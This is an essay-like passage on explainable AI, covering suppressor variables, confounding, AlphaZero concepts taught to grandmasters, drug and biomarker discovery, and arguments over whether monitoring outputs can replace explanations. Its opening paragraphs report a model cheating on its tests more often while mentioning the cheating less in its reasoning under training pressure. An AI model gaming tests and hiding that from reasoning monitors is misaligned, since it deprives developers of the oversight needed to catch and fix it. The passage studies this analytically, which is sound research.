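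The drop in wording was misleading, because someone who tracked it would have seen a great improvement while the model was cheating more. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the written reasoning from the grading process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. One small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in other models, but they are consistent with what Baker and colleagues found when they applied the pressure on purpose. An explanation loses its value for control when training rewards it for looking good, just as training on passengers' reactions would spoil a self-driving car's explanations. Dragan and Popa cite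 the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who reads in the reasoning that a model is cheating on its tests can still fix the tests.

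## Explaining to discover causes

People hope that explanations will help them learn from models that outperform them, such as AlphaGo Zero, an example Adadi and Berrada give. Scientists hope to learn from models of crops and diseases in the same way. *Goals of Interpretability* cites researchers who trained a model to predict almond yields, then used explanation methods to see how fertiliser affected the predicted yield.

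A grower who hears that "fertiliser raises yield" in such a study could take it to mean that the model predicts a higher yield when the fertiliser input rises, that orchards with more fertiliser produce more almonds, or that spreading more fertiliser would increase the grower's own yield. The grower needs to know whether the third is true, but explanation methods directly support only the first. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, observe that "explanation" in this field generally refers to how a model works rather than how the world works.

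### From the model to the data

A model can rely heavily on an input that has no relation to the outcome. Suppose a model has to recover a speaker's voice, s, from two microphones. One picks up the voice and the hum of an air conditioner, s + n. The other stands next to the air conditioner and picks up only the hum, n. The voice and the hum are independent. The perfect model subtracts the second input from the first:

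prediction = (s + n) − n = s

The weights are 1 and −1, so the second input counts as much as the first, although the hum contains no information about the voice. An input like this is called a suppressor because it improves predictions by removing noise from another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use a very similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to argue that popular explanation methods cannot support scientific discovery.

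Attributions for single moments are even more confusing than the weights. If the comparison is silence, with both inputs at 0, then an s of 3 and an n of 5 give inputs of 8 and 5 and attributions of +8 and −5. If s stays at 3 but n is −5, the inputs are −2 and −5, and the attributions become −2 and +5. The voice hasn't changed, but now the air conditioner seems to account for the entire output, and the speaker's microphone seems to count against it.

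The usual test of faithfulness doesn't catch the problem. An analyst deletes an input that the explanation ranks as important and checks whether the predictions get worse. If voice and hum vary equally, the two microphones together account for all the variation in the voice, while the first alone accounts for only half. Deleting the hum input therefore makes the predictions much worse, and the explanation passes. The explanation describes the model accurately, but it is a poor guide to which inputs are associated with speech.

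Haufe and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every input it gives a significant attribution is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and common versions of SHAP all lack it. Interpretable models don't solve the problem either, since the model in the example is already a two-term formula. A patient's age is a more realistic suppressor. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A researcher could easily mistake that correction for a discovery about age and the disease.

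Haufe and colleagues think a method needs this property for debugging as well as for discovery. That seems too strict for debugging. If the second microphone breaks, the output will be wrong, so an engineer needs to know that the model depends on it. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that a developer may want a list of every input a model uses. Their objection is much stronger for discovery, though *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

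Some methods do reject suppressors. Pattern, for example, relates each input separately to the model's output. In the example the output is s, which is independent of n, so Pattern gives the hum zero importance. Newer versions extend the idea to non-linear models under stated conditions. But the requirement can also exclude inputs that matter. Suppose a disease affects people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is then associated with the disease, so a method that meets the requirement has to ignore both, although together they determine who falls ill. Interactions like this are among the things researchers hope complex models will find.

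Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more optimistic about learning from models, provided researchers separate model audit from scientific inference. In an audit, a sceptical analyst checks the model against what people already know or require. In scientific inference, a researcher who has come to trust the model uses it to learn something new. The researcher should start with a question about the world and work out whether even a perfect model could answer it before choosing an explanation method and estimating its error.

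As an example, Freiesleben and colleagues examined how pupils' maths grades relate to their Portuguese grades, using data from schools in Portugal. A neural network given all the recorded attributes predicted maths grades much better than a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone, with a mean squared error of 8.9 instead of 16.0. No single weight in the network represents the relationship between the two subjects, so the researchers averaged the network's predictions over pupils at each Portuguese grade to produce a curve, and estimated how much it would vary with different data. The curve was reliable for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 on the 0 to 20 scale, and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few pupils.

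They averaged over realistic pupils because a model's outputs on artificial inputs, which LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on, are not evidence about real pupils. An auditor may still want to know how the model handles those inputs.

### From the data to causes

The grade curve still doesn't show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. Two things can be associated because a third, a confounder, influences both.

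The almond example shows how a confounder misleads. Suppose growers use more fertiliser on good soil, but soil alone determines the yield. The table gives made-up figures for 200 orchards, with yields in tonnes per hectare.

| Soil | Heavy fertiliser | Light fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 orchards, yield 3 | 20 orchards, yield 3 |
| Poor | 20 orchards, yield 2 | 80 orchards, yield 2 |

Orchards with heavy fertiliser average (80 × 3 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 2.8 tonnes, and those with light fertiliser average 2.2. A model given only the amount of fertiliser will predict these averages, and a faithful explanation will attribute 0.6 tonnes to heavy fertiliser. The association is real, but a grower who uses more fertiliser because of it will waste money.

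If the model is also given the soil type, it predicts every yield perfectly, but an analyst can still use it to get two different answers about the fertiliser's effect. Averaging its predictions over the orchards that actually received each amount, as in the study of grades, again gives 2.8 and 2.2. Another method, called partial dependence, is to set the fertiliser input to "heavy" for all 200 orchards, average the predictions, and repeat with "light". Both averages are 2.5, which correctly shows no effect.

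Freiesleben and colleagues note that partial dependence gives the causal effect if the model predicts well enough and the other inputs satisfy the backdoor criterion. To apply the criterion, a researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The other inputs must block every path that links fertiliser to yield through an arrow pointing into fertiliser, such as the path through soil, and none of them may be an effect of fertiliser. The diagram has to come from knowledge of orchards. If growers who use more fertiliser also water their trees more, and nobody recorded the watering, the calculated effect of fertiliser will include the effect of watering.

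Adding more inputs does not always help to reveal causes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* points out that a suppressor becomes associated with the outcome once the other input is known. If the first microphone reads 8, a hum of 5 means that the voice is 3, and a hum of 6 means that it is 2. An analyst who controlled for the first microphone would find a perfect relationship between the air conditioner and the speaker, although neither affects the other.

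An experiment removes the need to know every confounder. If a coin toss decides which orchards get heavy fertiliser, soil and watering can't influence the choice. Each group will have about as many orchards on good soil as on poor soil, so both will average about 2.5 tonnes. Without an experiment, a causal claim depends on assumptions about the causal structure that the data can't fully test. Researchers should state those assumptions so that others can dispute them.

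An input can also be an effect of the outcome. Fever helps a model predict flu, and a counterfactual explanation might be correct that a lower temperature would have changed the prediction, but cooling the patient wouldn't cure the infection. The loan applicant from the earlier examples doesn't have this problem, because the applicant wants a different output from the bank's model and only needs to know what would change that output.

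### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

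They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which they represented by a list of numbers, v. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with a worse sequence it had also considered. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ its activity along the worse one. A v that meets this condition measures something present to a greater degree in the better plan. They also reversed the inequality to find things that the better plan avoids.

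Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if this training helped with new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

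Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results, which were reported anonymously, were as follows:

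| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. The usual calculation across concepts would give at least 0.3 for these results. The improvement would probably still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

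The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who spent equally long studying strong AlphaZero moves that had no concept in common. The players may therefore have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They did make the comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games than on positions that taught a concept. The evidence that the concepts themselves help is therefore better for the weaker AlphaZero than for the grandmasters.

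One chess puzzle shows what people could learn from AlphaZero. A grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. Because the pawn has moved, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its original square. Moving one pawn and analysing the position again is an experiment, and it is easy to do in chess. The rules are also completely known, and AlphaZero learned by making moves and observing the results. A model trained on hospital records has neither advantage, so success in chess is weak evidence of how easily people could learn medicine from a model.

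The explanation in this study was a selection of positions grouped together, and the grandmasters had to work out the rest. Schut and colleagues warn that their own verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The evidence that people could learn from the selection came from the test with new puzzles.

### Antibiotics, Alzheimer's disease and knots

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong and colleagues used explanations to search for new drugs. They tested 39,312 compounds for activity against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million more compounds. They then used an algorithm to search each promising molecule for the part that accounted for its high predicted activity. Compounds that shared such a part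 formed a possible new class of antibiotics.

Wong and colleagues then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were especially common in the classes they had identified from the explanations. One class worked against strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and reduced infections in mice. The mouse experiments did not establish that the highlighted part of the molecule is responsible for this effect, which would take a comparison of nearly identical molecules with and without that part.

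A search like this can also succeed without explanations. Stokes and colleagues discovered the antibiotic halicin in 2020 by testing compounds that a neural network had scored highly. The explanations in the later study added a reason to treat several compounds as one class, which gives chemists a structure to vary when they design the next candidates.

More recently, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente built to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. It found that the model relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments, which Goodfire describes as a new class of biomarker for the disease. Goodfire then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, which reached an AUC of 0.78. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, the classifier also worked on an independent group of patients.

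The explanation suggested looking at fragment length, and the new classifier tested whether length carries information about the disease. Neither changed anything in a patient, so they provide no evidence that fragment length contributes to Alzheimer's. A diagnostic test doesn't need that evidence, because an effect of the disease can be as useful for detecting it as a cause. Confounding can still make a biomarker unreliable, for example if patients and healthy volunteers differ in age or if clinics handled their blood differently. Goodfire's *Customer Story* lists confounders and limited data among the project's difficulties. The finding is best treated as a promising lead, because Goodfire is reporting on its own work and calls its test of the biomarker a pilot study.

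Mathematicians can test an idea drawn from an explanation by trying to prove it. For *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict one property of knots, the signature, from measurements of their geometry. Attributions showed that the network relied mostly on three of the measurements. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity and conjectured a formula relating it to the signature. Although the explanation was faithful to the network, this first conjecture was false. It was close enough to the truth that, after finding counterexamples, they could correct it and prove a theorem.

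### Hypotheses and experiments

These cases support the common view that explanations supply hypotheses and experiments identify causes, but a later test identifies a cause only if somebody changes the suspected cause and observes the outcome. Wong and colleagues did that when they gave the drug to infected mice. Goodfire's test on new patients checked an association, and the second set of puzzles given to the grandmasters tested whether they had learned.

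The same view is too pessimistic about research where experiments are impossible. Researchers can't randomly assign people to decades of smoking, but they established that smoking causes lung cancer by ruling out other explanations for the association. A model can contribute to such an argument by estimating an association accurately, and partial dependence can turn the estimate into a causal effect when the causal diagram is right. But the model's explanation can't also serve as evidence for the diagram.

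As a source of hypotheses, explanations should be judged against specialists' hunches, simple statistics and the model's own ranking of candidates. Successful cases provide little information about how many other leads failed. The most informative comparison would give the same laboratory two lists of equal length, one chosen using explanations and one using only the model's scores, and count how many candidates on each list survive testing. The enrichment that Wong and colleagues found comes closest to this. If explanations mostly point to suppressors and confounders, their list will do worse, and the laboratory will have used its experiments to test factors that don't cause the outcome.

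## The argument that checking outputs makes explanations unnecessary

Explanations serve some purposes much better than others, and critics of explainable AI propose to do without them. If people test a system's outputs and track the results, the critics say, they already have what explanations were supposed to provide. The argument has four premises:

1. What people want from explanations is assurance that a system's decisions are accurate and fair.
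2. Output monitoring can give that assurance.
3. Explanations add little to it, because a system may make them up after the decision, as people often do.
4. Explanations are costly.

The conclusion is that a system need not be explainable as long as people monitor it.

The second and fourth premises depend on how much monitoring can detect and what drawbacks explanations have in practice. The first and third concern what explanations are for. If people want something besides assurance from explanations, even perfect monitoring won't provide it. Explanations may also be worth having despite their drawbacks if they improve on what monitoring provides.

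### Norvig's remarks and a stronger version of them

The best-known source of the argument is a talk that Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, gave in Sydney in June 2017. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google’s research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), Norvig said cognitive psychologists have discovered that people decide first and come up with an explanation when somebody asks, "and that may not be the true explanation". He thought machine learning might come to work the same way, with one system trained to give an answer and another trained to explain it.

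Norvig then imagined that a person or a machine had turned him down for a loan and told him he didn't have enough collateral, meaning property the lender could take if he failed to repay. That might be the real reason, or the lender might not have liked the colour of his skin, and he couldn't tell which from the explanation. But someone who looked at the lender's decisions across a wide variety of cases could find a bias that no single decision would reveal. Norvig concluded that "it's good to have the explanation" and good to have checks as well. He also mentioned probing a system by changing the input a little and seeing whether the output changes.

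Norvig was therefore asking for both monitoring and explanations. He asserted the second premise in the case of bias, and he supported the third by doubting that explanations are always true. In the quoted remarks, he did not claim that assurance is all people want, that explanations are too burdensome, or that a monitored system can do without them.

In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada paraphrase Norvig as making a stronger claim, that people could gauge the credibility of a system's results "simply by observing its outputs over time". Their paraphrase extends his point from bias to credibility in general and leaves out his approval of explanations.

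Adadi and Berrada partly agree with the stronger view. They accept that explainability is expensive and not always necessary, but argue that the need for it depends on how opaque the system is and how well the field of use tolerates error. A system that chooses advertisements needs little explaining because a bad choice does hardly any harm. A diagnostic system needs much more because its mistakes can hurt patients and discourage hospitals from using such systems.

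Critics who write about medicine argue that where mistakes hurt patients, hospitals should use whichever system makes the fewest, whether or not anyone can explain it. Adadi and Berrada's reply holds only if explanations help people prevent or correct errors, and that has to be shown for each use.

### Medicine without mechanisms

In their 2017 paper on evaluating explanations, Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so thoroughly, and tested the system so well in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include software that sorts post by postcode and software that keeps aircraft from colliding. The second example shows that high stakes alone don't create a need for explanation. They think the need arises when people cannot fully specify what they want from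 a system, because people cannot test for something they haven't specified. A bank can measure how many borrowers repay, but it cannot test whether its lending is fair if it hasn't settled what fairness requires.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that testing should often come before explanation in medicine. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant causes well, but doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies in the belief that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

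London wants regulators to limit each AI system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the system with existing care and measure patient outcomes, followed by regular audits. This is a little more demanding than the view Buijsman (2026) attributes to him in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, that accuracy is the only relevant consideration.

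London also responds to the asthma case, arguing that nobody had validated the pneumonia model for deciding whom to admit. On this view, the case calls for better testing, and a readable model may even tempt doctors to mistake its associations for causes. But somebody has to suspect a mismatch between the data and the decision before designing a test for it, and in the pneumonia project that suspicion came from a rule people could read.

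Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) reports a similar view from Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford. Shah gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Doctors who learned this might distrust the model, although its predictions were accurate and they could use them to decide when to call the family. Shah says that for this purpose, they only needed to know that the model had been right nine times out of the last ten.

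The explanation does reveal a possible problem that the accuracy figure doesn't. If the priest came because staff already believed the patient was dying, the model was partly repeating their judgement. It would then be least useful where a prediction would help most, for patients whose decline nobody had noticed.

Two papers from 2021 apply the third premise to post hoc explanations in health care. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues object that a surrogate only approximates the black box, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind the prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam point out that a heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced the prediction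 but not what in that part was important. The highlighted area might contain a sign of pneumonia, the edge of the heart and a texture no radiologist would use, and the doctor has to guess which of them mattered.

Both papers recommend thorough validation instead. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most medical AI devices, usually without a clinical trial, because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

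None of these writers rejects explanation in every setting, and some make exceptions for cases much like Norvig's. Shah thinks the law should require a causal explanation when an automated system denies someone a loan, bail, housing or a job interview. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model for this, even a less accurate one, because patients competing for a scarce treatment are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. The medical version of the argument is therefore strongest when everyone involved wants a correct diagnosis, and weaker when an institution distributes benefits among people with competing claims.

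### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

A good test record shows that a system is usually right. Several critics of requiring explanations use a theory of knowledge called reliabilism to argue that this record entitles a doctor to believe the system's output for the next patient. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. For example, people rely on their memory of yesterday's breakfast without knowing any neuroscience.

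In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek applied the theory to computer simulations, which involve too many calculations for anyone to follow. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. In one of their examples, quoted by Buijsman, a doctor can justifiably trust a recommended chemotherapy dose because the system that recommended it is reliable.

Their version, computational reliabilism, requires more than a good test score. Reliability also depends on the methods the developers used, the competence of the experts involved and whether the outputs are a sensible basis for the decision. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test but would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

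That system is easy to reject because the fault is visible in its inputs. But the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag took ordinary photographs as inputs, which any expert would have accepted as a proper basis for recognising horses. Experts could object only after a heat map and edited pictures showed that it relied on the tag. If reliability requires a sensible basis for each output, people sometimes need an explanation to find out whether a system is reliable.

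Buijsman also separates justifying a belief from justifying a decision. Reliabilism may show that a doctor is entitled to believe an output, but a theory of knowledge doesn't settle the moral question of whether a hospital is entitled to base a serious decision on it.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) makes the critics' case in its most general form. It argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is mostly a means to some further end. Pedeferri's summary of the paper, published under the same title (2021), quotes one of its comparisons. An explanation that traces an input's path through a neural network gives a cause but not a justification, like the reply of someone who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing.

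According to Buijsman, Krishnan considers three reasons people demand interpretability. The first is to justify relying on an output, and for this she appeals to reliabilism. The second is to prevent discrimination, and she thinks it is enough to examine the distribution of outcomes and apply existing techniques for correcting bias. The third is to reconcile a system's output with a person's own judgement when the two conflict, and she suggests that the person needs to know only which features the system used.

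Buijsman doubts the third answer because showing people how important each feature was has done little to improve their decisions. This evidence is indirect, since a plain list of inputs differs from importance scores. But the third answer still relies on explanation. A doctor who learns that the system did not use information about a patient's recent surgery has received a partial explanation, and it might be the most useful fact the doctor could have. Krishnan acknowledges that her paper makes no decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

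### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent asks a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Refusing a loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine does it. Flagging a card payment as possible fraud does not, because the customer can confirm the payment.

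Robbins then presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to use explainable machine learning for decisions of the first kind. An explanation is useful only if a person can check that its reasons are acceptable. To do that, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But someone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program, whose reasons are plain from the start, and would not need machine learning.

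The last step is the weak one, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. The bank in the loan example could decide that income, debt and length of employment are proper grounds, but not know that a year of employment should count as much as 7.5 thousand of income. A training procedure can estimate these weights from past loans, and people can then check whether they are reasonable.

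People can also recognise a bad reason without having listed it beforehand. Nobody would have thought to forbid using a source tag as evidence of a horse. Robbins accepts that an explanation may point to a good reason nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease, but says researchers could test it and program it by hand. This might work for one eye colour, but it is hardly practical for the many small patterns by which a network recognises a tumour.

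Robbins reaches the opposite conclusion about loans from the defenders of black boxes, with whom he is often grouped. He would use opaque machine learning only for decisions that don't need an explanation, and good monitoring of the outputs doesn't change his view. One of his examples is Cortis, which listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins reasons that it cannot do harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he acknowledges a concern that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one, so whether an output is harmless can change as people get used to the system.

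His example of software that classifies moles as malignant or benign supports the critics more clearly. One such system performed worse on dark skin. Its explanation for a single mole would not have mentioned skin colour, because the system did not use skin colour to classify moles. Comparing its results for light and dark skin would reveal the problem.

### What people want besides assurance

Suppose monitoring works perfectly, and the bank can prove that 95% of its loan decisions are correct and that errors are equally common in every group. That doesn't help an applicant who is among the other 5% because a clerk typed their income as 40 instead of 60. They need to know which figure the bank used. An applicant the bank was right to refuse may still want to know what would get them approved next year.

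Assurance alone does not fully achieve any of Adadi and Berrada's four purposes for explanations. Krishnan and London do not go through these purposes, but their arguments suggest how they might answer.

| Purpose | What assurance leaves out | A likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Justify | Grounds for contesting this refusal, and what the applicant could change | Krishnan: find the most direct means, such as showing applicants their data and letting a person review the case |
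| Control | The cause of a fault that monitoring has detected | London: restrict the system to tasks on which it has passed tests |
| Improve | What to change in the model or its data | Krishnan: try several changes and keep whatever improves the results |
| Discover | Hypotheses about how the world works | London: don't expect causes from a model of associations |

The answer about justification is partly right. In the US study of credit reports, people got errors corrected after seeing only their data. But Buijsman points out that an applicant may accept all the data and dispute the reasoning. Someone who has worked for only two years because of a long illness might argue that the bank should not hold this against them. They can't make that argument if they don't know that length of employment affected the decision. For objections of this kind, Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation.

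The answers on control and improvement are workable in practice. An engineer can withdraw a faulty system, or retrain it repeatedly until the tests improve, without understanding what went wrong. An explanation may shorten the search for a fix, so the disagreement here is about efficiency. On discovery, London's answer concedes that checking outputs cannot replace explanations. He warns people against expecting causal knowledge from such models, but a chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule to vary cannot learn that from a record of the model's accuracy.

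Krishnan could give up the first premise and argue that other means can serve every purpose people have for explanations. This is a better claim, but monitoring alone no longer supports it, because each purpose needs its own substitute. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* takes a similar approach. It argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes as a way to seek the same benefits.

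But some of these goods are not outcomes. Buijsman collects several arguments that people should be able to understand and influence decisions about their own lives, even if their involvement would not change the results. These include Vredenburgh's case for informed self-advocacy and Seth Lazar's argument that those who hold power over others through AI owe them explanations if that power is to be democratically legitimate. A critic who cares only about results can reject these arguments, but then the first premise describes what the critic wants rather than what people in general want.

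Buijsman's own argument is that explanations can matter even to someone who cares only about results, because the accuracy of the final decisions can differ from the system's. Suppose a system is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 90% of the time, a doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 63% of cases and disagree in 34%. If the doctor sides with the system in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, the final diagnosis is right in 63% + 17% = 80% of cases. A system that is right only 85% of the time would lead to more correct diagnoses if the doctor always followed it.

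People don't always follow good advice. In one study that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. People can also rely too much on a system. Among 181 professional recruiters who assessed job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

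These results show that the bank or hospital has to monitor the decisions people make with the system's help as well as the system's outputs, but not that it has to explain those outputs. Babic and colleagues already ask for trials with the intended users, which would measure how well people and the system perform together. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer an explainable but less accurate process. If outcomes are what matter, the case for explanations depends on whether they help people rely on the system appropriately. The experiments with clinicians and mazes suggest that they do so mainly when they make an answer easy to check.

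Buijsman proposes using opaque systems where their outputs don't need explaining. At one health insurance company, software pays claims automatically when they score high enough. It sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI advice and can explain each rejection. A bank could likewise let an opaque system approve loans but never reject them.

This would protect refused applicants better than monitoring alone, but monitoring would still be needed. If the black box approved men more readily than women with the same finances, more women would have to wait for an employee's decision, and some would be refused when similar men had been approved. The employee could explain each refusal well without mentioning this disparity, which only a comparison of outcomes would reveal.

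### Whether explanations are worth having if people invent them

The third premise rests on a comparison with people, for which the classic evidence is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

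In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised how often people gave the related answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Participants explained their answers not by the word pairs but by reasons such as their mother using Tide or their liking the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, without observing the actual one.

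The experiments also support Norvig's preferred method. Nisbett and Wilson found what really influenced people's choices by comparing many choices made under different conditions, which is a form of output monitoring. The hint tests of language models' written reasoning use the same design.

But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right about the causes of their behaviour, particularly when those causes are obvious and plausible. Their experiments mostly studied influences that nobody would suspect, so the results do not show that people always invent their reasons. A loan officer who applies a written limit on debt can cite the limit, and a colleague can check it against the file.

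An explanation that may be false can still be useful. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that people's explanations are unlikely to reveal how their brains work, but may convey useful information. Buijsman adds that others can judge the stated reasons for themselves. If a loan officer says that they refused an applicant for having too much debt, a manager can check whether the debt is too high, even if something else caused the refusal. The manager can also point out the inconsistency if the officer approves the next applicant with the same debt. An explanation from software is useful in these ways only if the bank takes responsibility for it.

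An auditor can repeat a model's decision with one fact changed, but nobody can put a loan officer back into the same state of mind to do this. The comparison with people hides that advantage. To find out whether collateral or skin colour caused the refusal in Norvig's example, the auditor can resubmit the application with more collateral, and then with a different skin colour, or a different value for whatever stands in for it in the data. Norvig was right that reading the explanation would not settle the matter, but testing it this way might, even for a single decision.

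Norvig himself suggested probing systems with altered inputs, and Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for varied inputs as an alternative to explanations. But such a probe can yield a counterfactual explanation that is exactly true of the model. The objection that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box applies to surrogate models, but not to these counterfactuals. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about all explanations, though it holds for many heat maps and for any untested explanation.

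There is also some direct evidence that explanations can help people judge when to rely on a system. In a study by Nicolas Spatola that Buijsman describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. Monitoring accuracy would eventually have revealed the drop, but people who can use an explanation to check an answer may catch an error before they act on it.

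### Whether machines should explain themselves better than people do

If people explain themselves so badly, it may seem unfair to expect more of machines. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, 2019) argues that critics of algorithms often ask for the inner workings of a model but not those of a brain, and that this double standard comes from overestimating how transparent people are.

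The charge of a double standard is a reason not to demand a full account of a network's calculations. It doesn't show that machine decisions need no explanation, because we could also treat people and machines equally by asking more of people. US rules on credit refusals already apply the same standard to both.

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, describing two kinds of situation in which people may demand more transparency from algorithms than from human beings. They apply their arguments to areas such as automated transport. Driving errors show why the demand can be reasonable. If a driver brakes needlessly and blames sun glare, other people can assess this explanation because they know how glare affects their own sight. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars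 on the motorway. Experience with human drivers would not have prepared anyone for that error, and every car running the software can repeat it. Engineers can also change the software, so finding the cause of one error can prevent many more.

The moon example also supports the other side. As Buijsman acknowledges, people could guess the cause from the output alone, because the moon has the shape and colour of the light. Explanations of a system's inner workings matter more when the cause of an error is harder to guess, but even then the people who need them are mostly engineers and investigators. The argument gives much less reason to set a higher standard for the letter a bank sends an applicant.

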